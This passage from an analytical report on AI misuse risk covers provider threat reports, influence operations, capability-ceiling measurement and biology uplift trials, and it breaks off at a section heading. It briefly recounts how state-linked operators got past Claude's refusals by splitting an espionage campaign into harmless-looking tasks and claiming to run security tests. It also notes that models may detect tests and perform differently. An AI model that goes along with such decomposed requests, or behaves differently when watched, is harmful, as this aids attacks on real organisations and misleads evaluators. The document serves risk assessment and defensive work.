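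How much an open model adds to what people can do depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with web search but almost nothing compared with an open model released a month earlier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later modify the model.

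### What the providers see

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can read what users typed, including what they tried and failed to do. Their investigators look for suspicious accounts, link them to activity elsewhere, ban them and sometimes publish threat reports on what they found. These reports are the main source of information on observed misuse.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on the largest collection of cases, with more than 12,000 real attempts from over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued these attempts. Most of the examples listed are mundane, such as researching publicly known flaws, writing more convincing scam emails or getting help with scripts. The researchers used these cases and records of past breaches to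 choose seven common types of attack. They then looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, because AI would change the economics of an attack most by reducing what those stages require.

Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model even for its time, on 50 unpublished challenges related to those stages. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection, at 40%, and lowest for exploiting flaws, at about 6%. They concluded that AI was mainly giving attackers more speed and scale, and was not giving them breakthrough abilities. The score is long out of date, but the method is still useful because it uses the record of misuse to decide which capabilities to test.

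OpenAI's investigators reached a similar view of their own users. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, and describes attackers who mostly added AI to their existing ways of working. A year earlier, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) had counted more than 20 operations since the start of that year. The pace of cases hardly changed, although many more people were using ChatGPT. The number of published cases also depends on how many investigators a company employs and what it chooses to publish, so the steady pace does not show that misuse was flat.

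Anthropic has reported more serious cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

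According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators got around Claude's refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm running tests. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check the account.

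The case supports the claim about speed and scale, because the group relied mostly on standard hacking tools and succeeded against few of its targets. But that claim can quickly become less reassuring. Six months after Rodriguez and colleagues published their study, a few people could supervise attacks on some 30 organisations. Such a change raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, even if no attack is more sophisticated.

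### Elections as a test

Researchers can use elections to compare forecasts of AI misuse with results. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry, et al., 2023) warned that easy-to-use text generators could lead propagandists without technical skills to adopt language models. By 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections, such tools were widely available, and many commentators expected large numbers of convincing fakes.

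Propagandists adopted AI tools but found few readers. In 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported that none of the networks it described had attracted meaningful engagement from real people. Later that year, Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people who did intend to deceive could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an actor. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

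This is a marginal-risk argument, and the cases fit it well. But a list of publicly known images, recordings and videos would not include a chatbot that changed people's minds in private conversation. And the reviewers could only estimate what a deceiver might have achieved without AI.

The record since then is mostly similar, with one large exception. OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Category 1, the lowest, covers activity on one platform with no sign of wider pick-up. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), two China-linked campaigns about American technology policy scored 1 and 2. One of them attacked the building of data centres, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI is not neutral on that subject. A Russian campaign built around a fake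 Israeli think tank also reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed its first Category 5 operation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators had run a fake research centre in Latin America, and that politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on the campaign's material. In Peru, the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one of these events led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers.

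AI seems to have contributed little to this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by local staff who did not know whom they worked for. The operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for, so their accounts of their impact need checking.

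An Iranian operation disclosed at the same time relied on AI more directly. It used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines, and about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

Experiments on persuasion point to a larger risk. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because people gave real money, the donation result is hard to explain as mere politeness.

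The finding is compatible with the weak record of influence operations because participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to the system, whereas a propagandist first has to get a stranger's attention and keep it. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots by choice, so anyone who controlled or secretly influenced a popular chatbot would already have the audience that fake accounts lack. That influence would not show up in a database of deepfakes. The election record therefore justifies a low risk estimate for mass-produced fakes, but it is much weaker evidence about persuasion in conversation.

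### What the record can miss

A provider sees only what happens on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a single ChatGPT account belonging to a Chinese operation against government critics. CyberScoop reported that the operation appeared to have hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could describe all this only because the user had uploaded internal reports to ChatGPT. Supporters of observed misuse can fairly reply that one careless account exposed a whole operation, and that outsiders add evidence. For example, *Cheap Tricks*, by the influence-operations investigator Graphika, found many campaigns that used AI for low-quality, mass-produced content. This reply still depends on attackers being careless.

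Skilled attackers are less likely to be detected, which distorts the record as well as shrinking it. Suppose amateurs make 900 attempts a year and investigators detect half, while skilled attackers make 100 and investigators detect 5%. The record then contains 450 amateur attempts and five skilled ones. Skilled attackers make 10% of all attempts but only about 1% of the recorded ones, and an analyst who extrapolated from the record would fund the wrong defences. Collecting more reports of the same type would not correct this. The espionage campaign suggests that the problem has limits, since even a state-sponsored group chose a commercial product whose owner could monitor its activity. But that group may have been unusual in choosing such a product, or other groups may do the same without being caught.

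Developers have no logs of how people use open-weight models, but the harm often leaves traces. Victims and journalists documented fake sexual images without the developers' help. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described malicious software that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. Investigators could study the software, which sent requests to an open-weight Chinese model while it ran. AI's involvement is harder to detect in fraud, since a stolen payment looks the same whoever wrote the email. Total losses can still provide a rough check, because banks would have noticed if AI had multiplied fraud tenfold.

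Data on observed misuse doesn't help much with estimating the risk of very rare disasters. Suppose capable models have been available for three years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. At the 95% confidence level, those three years would rule out only an annual risk above 63%. For epidemic terrorism, Righetti had only about two relevant attempts to work from, even with three decades of cases.

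Counting attempts as well as successes gives a much tighter limit on the risk. Suppose providers would notice one attempt in ten and have noticed none in three years, and one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. An analyst could then be 95% confident that there were fewer than 30 attempts, or ten a year, which puts the annual risk of a catastrophe below about 1%. This is the best argument for investing in monitoring even where no harm has occurred. But the estimate depends on providers recognising serious attempts and on the success rate staying the same. If a new model raised that rate to one in 20, ten attempts a year would mean a 39% annual chance of at least one success, even though the record before the model's release would be the same.

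Supporters of starting from observed misuse accept that a new capability can justify revising a risk estimate before anyone has misused that capability, but they want the revision to be based on evidence about performance, such as controlled uplift trials. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of, and they expect marginal risk to change as models and defences change.

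The timing is most awkward for open-weight models, because observed use begins only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The developer can study how people misused earlier models, or first offer the new one through its own servers and watch what users do. Such a trial would catch common misuse such as fraud, but might end without any attempt at the rare misuse that would matter most.

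## When the measured ceiling is too low

A measured ceiling is the best result testers got from a model with their own tools, in a limited number of runs, at the time of the test. A developer that relies on this result assumes that none of the attackers it is considering will do better. If one can, the ceiling is too low, and an inability argument that depends on it fails.

Errors in these tests mostly make the measured ceiling too low, because testers can miss abilities a model has but cannot create ones it lacks. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and its best achievable performance. Models may also detect a test and perform differently than they would in real use.

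### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who runs it 30 times will see no success 97% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *n* is the number of attempts. The tester's report of no successes in 30 runs would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model cannot do the task.

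At the 95% confidence level, 30 failures with no successes show only that the success rate is below about 9.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Pass@k, a common score for repeated attempts, does not solve the problem because it uses the runs already on record to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If all the recorded runs failed, the estimate is zero.

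The costs also favour the attacker. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the average cost of a long run on a cyber task at about $10, so an attacker could make 1,000 attempts for about $10,000. To keep the chance of any of them succeeding below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 19,500. A tester would need about 58,000 runs, all of them failures, to establish this, costing roughly $580,000 for a single task.

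These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep trying. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can copy or reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from live systems that react to failures, for instance by locking an account. Its model allows retries up to a set limit against the first type, but only one attempt against the second. Even where retries were possible, each additional attempt helped less than the one before.

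The attacker also has to recognise a success. In cyberattacks this is usually easy, because the attacker either gains access or does not. Someone with 1,000 laboratory protocols, one of which would work, would have to test them in a laboratory to find it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar limit on ordinary tasks, where running a model many times helped less than it could have because the model often failed to pick out its own correct answer. The 63% figure is therefore more realistic for finding software flaws than for biology.

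Success can also depend on how people phrase a request. Suppose users send a model a million requests for dangerous information. Ten of the requests each have a 5% chance of getting a useful answer, and the rest have no chance. The chance that at least one user gets a useful answer is about 40%, but a random test sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from a small sample. They measured the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so they could fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were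 within a factor of ten of the true value. Even with that wide margin of error, a forecast is more useful than a report of no harmful answers. However, the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, as real ones might.

### Better tools and larger budgets

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it better and choosing the best of many answers. It expresses each gain as the increase in training compute (computing power) that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By the paper's estimate of $50 million for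 GPT-4's training compute, that would be under $500,000, so people who could never afford to train such a model could afford to improve one. The gains are rough estimates based on other researchers' published results, and many apply only to particular tasks.

Wei and colleagues measured a gain of this kind for hacking. They let an open-weight coding model improve without outside help, by methods such as retrying, rewriting its own prompts and training on its own successful solutions. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, they raised its score on 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students by more than 40% relative to the starting level. OpenAI's much more expensive training of gpt-oss had little effect on professional-level challenges, which suggests that elicitation helps most when a model is already close to success.

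An attacker can also let a model work for longer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model reads and writes, to keep tests affordable. According to AISI, the cap seldom mattered in cyber tests until late 2025, because models got stuck well before they reached it. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so there was no obvious place to set the cap.

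The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far larger inference compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain over results at the typical published budget, or at the top of the range where published budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
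|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains behind the two large averages varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, however, models gained almost nothing even with a budget more than 600 times as large. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a ceiling from a cyber test is more likely to be too low than one from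 a test of written advice.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's data on ten models and 71 hacking challenges. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 briefing, describes a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound on capability, so a developer would be wrong to report it as a ceiling.

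The briefing also describes how much the token budget affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, the cyber horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with that budget. Testers who give every model the same small budget will therefore underestimate both current capability and the pace of progress.

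Some models reach a plateau. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave models up to 32 times the normal time limit and found that smaller open-weight models solved many more tasks before levelling off below the strongest models. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on hacking challenges, though unevenly, and brought almost no improvement on a defensive task. A plateau makes a measured ceiling more credible, but only for the way the model was used in that test. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that as gains from one long session shrink, spending the same tokens on several sessions can work better.

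### A newer version of the same model

AISI's cyber ranges are practice networks on which a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

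AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Another model, GPT-5.5, also completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six could be chance, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement. Anyone who had treated the April result as Mythos Preview's ceiling would have been wrong within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

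The token budget also affected the measured ceiling. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so AISI would have recorded no completions if it had stopped every attempt at 10 million. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million limit.

The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore show that an earlier measurement was too low for this kind of network, but they do not show that attackers could now break into any company.

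### Missing routes and many attackers

More runs and larger budgets do not help if the test leaves out the route that an attacker would take. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has entered the network. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that real attackers have more than one way in, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and that only one has to work. If the two ways succeed with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, independently of each other, then:

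*P(entry) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deception works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 30% of the time. An attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. If the attacker then completes the rest of the attack 30% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 13% of the time. A tester who had thought only of deception would have estimated 6%.

Repeated attempts and additional routes can also raise the ceiling in the earlier example of two routes to harm. The 30% ceiling applies only to an attacker who tries one route once. Ten independent attempts at the better route could raise it to 97%.

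Many attackers can pose a high total risk even if each has a low ceiling. If 1,000 people each attack a different target once, with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%. Lockouts on live systems after a few failures would not prevent this, because each person attacks only once.

How many people can try to misuse a model depends partly on how its developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their estimates of expected harm by multiplying the harm from AI by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for one restricted to approved users, and possibly above 1 for an open-weight model. These values are assumptions, and Anterola and colleagues call for better data. But their approach shows that two models with identical test results can pose very different total risks.

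### How quickly a bound ages

Even an accurate ceiling becomes outdated as tools improve, computing becomes cheaper and developers release better models. Estimates of how fast this happens have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. AISI did not yet know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

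In their survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone to write elite exploits, a scenario they call Elite Exploit Uplift. According to their summary, the median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the first round. The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic previewed Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now say that both forecasts appear conservative.

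They do not think the capability has arrived, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. Their evidence on Mythos also came from Anthropic's expert teams, which had very large computing budgets, rather than from moderately skilled hackers. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would qualify. A developer that had planned around even the earlier median would have expected at least three years to prepare.

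### Margins, retesting and expiry dates

Supporters of capability ceilings reply that testers can allow for these errors, for example by adding a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which safeguards begin below the capability level considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. Testers can base the margin on measured gaps. In AISI's data, a 20-fold increase in the token budget lengthened the cyber horizon about sevenfold, so a developer that tests only at the smaller budget would need at least a sevenfold margin. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress. With a wide margin, developers will sometimes restrict models that were safe to release.

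Better testing can reduce the margin. AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Testers can use this figure to set a bound because it is directly comparable with an attacker's budget. It usually falls at first as each attempt gets more tokens, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will never succeed.

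Developers also need to retest whenever a model or the tools around it change. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of twelve published safety policies specify how often to evaluate models. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that a fixed schedule is not enough and that developers should also test each new checkpoint.

An expiry date makes it explicit how long a bound should last. If capability grows at a steady rate:

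*Months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ measured level)*

Suppose a developer considers a cyber horizon of 16 hours dangerous and measures 2 hours for the best available models, which is three doublings lower. The bound would last 24 months under AISI's November 2025 estimate and about 14 months under its February 2026 estimate. But if the developer had tested with 50 million tokens and measured 14 hours, the bound would last less than one month under the February estimate. The formula applies to the best models at any time. A bound on a single model with fixed weights should last longer, because only the tools, techniques and prices around it change.

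Finally, testers can limit the claim to a specific attacker, budget and period. AISI words some of its results this way. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. A developer could similarly claim that a lone hacker with $10,000 has less than a 5% chance of completing a particular attack with its model in the next six months. By the earlier calculation, supporting even this claim with failed runs alone would be expensive, so the developer would also need evidence that the model fails at much easier tasks.

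Such a claim is narrower than "the model cannot do this", but others can see when it no longer applies, for example because computing has become cheaper or a wealthier group has obtained the model. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so defenders can use an expiry date only to judge how long they have to prepare.

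## When the ceiling is far above the likely harm

A developer that fears its ceiling is too low can widen the safety margin or assume a more capable attacker. If it goes far enough, actual harm will almost certainly stay below the ceiling, but the ceiling may no longer help with decisions. For example, if the worst case for every leading model is millions of deaths, that figure gives a developer no reason to restrict one model and release another.

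### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies produced an estimate of this kind in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite in 1957, the agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs it would soon have. They had few pictures of Soviet territory, so they reasoned largely from what Soviet industry could produce. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

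| Date of estimate | Main basis | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | What the Soviet Union could produce | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Early 1960 | What it would probably build | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | Later evidence | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate may have been right about Soviet industry. But the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was huge, took hours to prepare and needed an expensive launch site, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for a better missile.

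In January 1960 the US defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the intelligence agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviet Union would probably do, and not just what it could do. The new estimate was still at least 35 times too high. The agencies came close only when satellites allowed them to count launchers. Their experience shows the danger of treating a ceiling as a forecast, but it gives little support to replacing the ceiling with a guess about intent, because the analysts needed to know what was holding the Soviet Union back.

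### What a passed test shows

Capability tests can also produce a ceiling that is correct but far above the likely harm. A model that fails well-chosen proxy tasks probably can't help an attacker much, but passing them does not establish that a model is dangerous, because the attacker may still fail at any of the other steps of an attack. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, calls this asymmetry "one-directionality."

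The blog illustrates this with a series of biology tests. AISI commissioned questions that were hard to answer by searching online, and the best models did as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look things up. But laboratory work requires more than knowledge. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, tested whether models could find faults in laboratory procedures, and the models scored well below PhD level. A developer could find that result reassuring until its models improved.

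Once a model passed, a sceptic could object that a novice would not know what to ask it. If a laboratory trial then showed that novices could use the model's advice, the sceptic could reply that the practice virus was easier to make than a dangerous one, or that few terrorists have a professional laboratory. Each objection is reasonable, but a developer that does not want to restrict its model can always find another.

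The blog therefore proposes that people agree in advance on a result that would justify costly safeguards. It suggests a trial in which non-experts get $50,000 each, about three months and a basic laboratory, and try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have help from AI.

How much a pass should raise concern depends on how many harmless models also pass. If every dangerous model passes the test:

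*P(dangerous, given a pass) = d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × f)*

Here *d* is the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and *f* is the share of harmless models that pass. Suppose *d* is 10%. If one harmless model in ten passes, a pass raises the probability of danger to 53%. If nine in ten pass, it raises the probability only to 11%, so the developer learns almost nothing. In both cases a failure would show that the model is harmless, but only because the formula assumes that testers never miss a dangerous ability.

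### When every leading model passes

A test is saturated when most leading models score near the top. Developers can then no longer use it to rank those models or to tell whether a new model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last.

Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed eight AI developers' biological evaluations. Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks and clearly outscored human experts.

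Other kinds of test were hard for outsiders to interpret. In one trial, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the level of significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. It did not explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Four of the eight developers had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. But they also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the tests could not rule this out. These conclusions are consistent because a saturated test does not change the estimate of risk, so the decision depends on how much risk a developer will accept while uncertain.

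The main exception in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. Experts scored about 22% on it, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Those scores leave room for improvement, so the test can still rank models. But developers can no longer use it to reassure people that their models do worse than experts, and METR (2026) observes that most biology benchmarks no longer offer that reassurance.

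Developers have responded by writing harder and more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that involve raw experimental data, because the images in scientific papers may be clearer than what scientists see at work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Such tests can again distinguish between the leading models for a while, but they still leave out the physical work, where sceptics expect most attackers to fail.

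Another approach is to combine many tests into one score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents such an index, and scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. The index also cannot show at what score a model becomes dangerous. SecureBio expects biology to have no single clear threshold, because harm depends on physical work as well as on the model.

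### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can find out how much a high score matters by giving people the model and watching what they do with it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study from 2024 in which RAND asked 45 people to plan a biological attack. Those with a language model did not write significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The models in that study are now far out of date.

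More recent models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

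The laboratory trial that CSIS cites, the largest of its kind, had a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a harmless virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing all three tasks in the core sequence.

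| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is one person. The researchers designed the trial to detect a large effect on a task they expected many people to complete. So few completed it that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

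Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The estimate does fit the finding that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

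The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials secretly and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so Righetti's 1% laboratory success rate for STEM graduates is compatible with the trial's 6.6%. In other ways the trial was harder. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, while a committed attacker might persist for a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

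The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, and its results surprised most experts and superforecasters, according to METR, which took part in the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked forecasters about a future repeat of the trial. They predicted that if it found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They therefore expected risk to rise less than uplift, as it does in Righetti's model.

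Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four leading models. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. For an open-weight model, a trial's result could arrive too late to be useful.

### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

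One explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, which a language model cannot provide, and that risk assessments give this too little weight.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed the argument from the history of biological weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so written instructions are rarely enough. She found that even states with large budgets seldom got the results they expected. In her account, much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams whose members have worked together for years, and bad management can destroy it. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because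 people who are forbidden to talk to one another cannot learn from one another's mistakes.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, is the standard example among terrorist groups. It had trained scientists, ample money and a clear wish to kill large numbers of people. In the early 1990s it tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax and released material in and around Tokyo several times, with no confirmed deaths. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult staffed the work with its own followers and kept it secret, so it had little access to people who could have corrected its errors.

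An analyst who set a ceiling from Aum's money, staff and intent would have predicted a biological catastrophe. That ceiling was far too high for biological weapons, but the case is less reassuring about terrorism in general because Aum turned to chemical weapons. In 1995 it released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The ceiling was much closer to the harm Aum caused by this route.

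Long chains of difficult steps partly explain such failures. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of success. The whole plan would succeed less than 1% of the time, and Olvera concludes that help with only some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low.

### If AI removes the bottleneck

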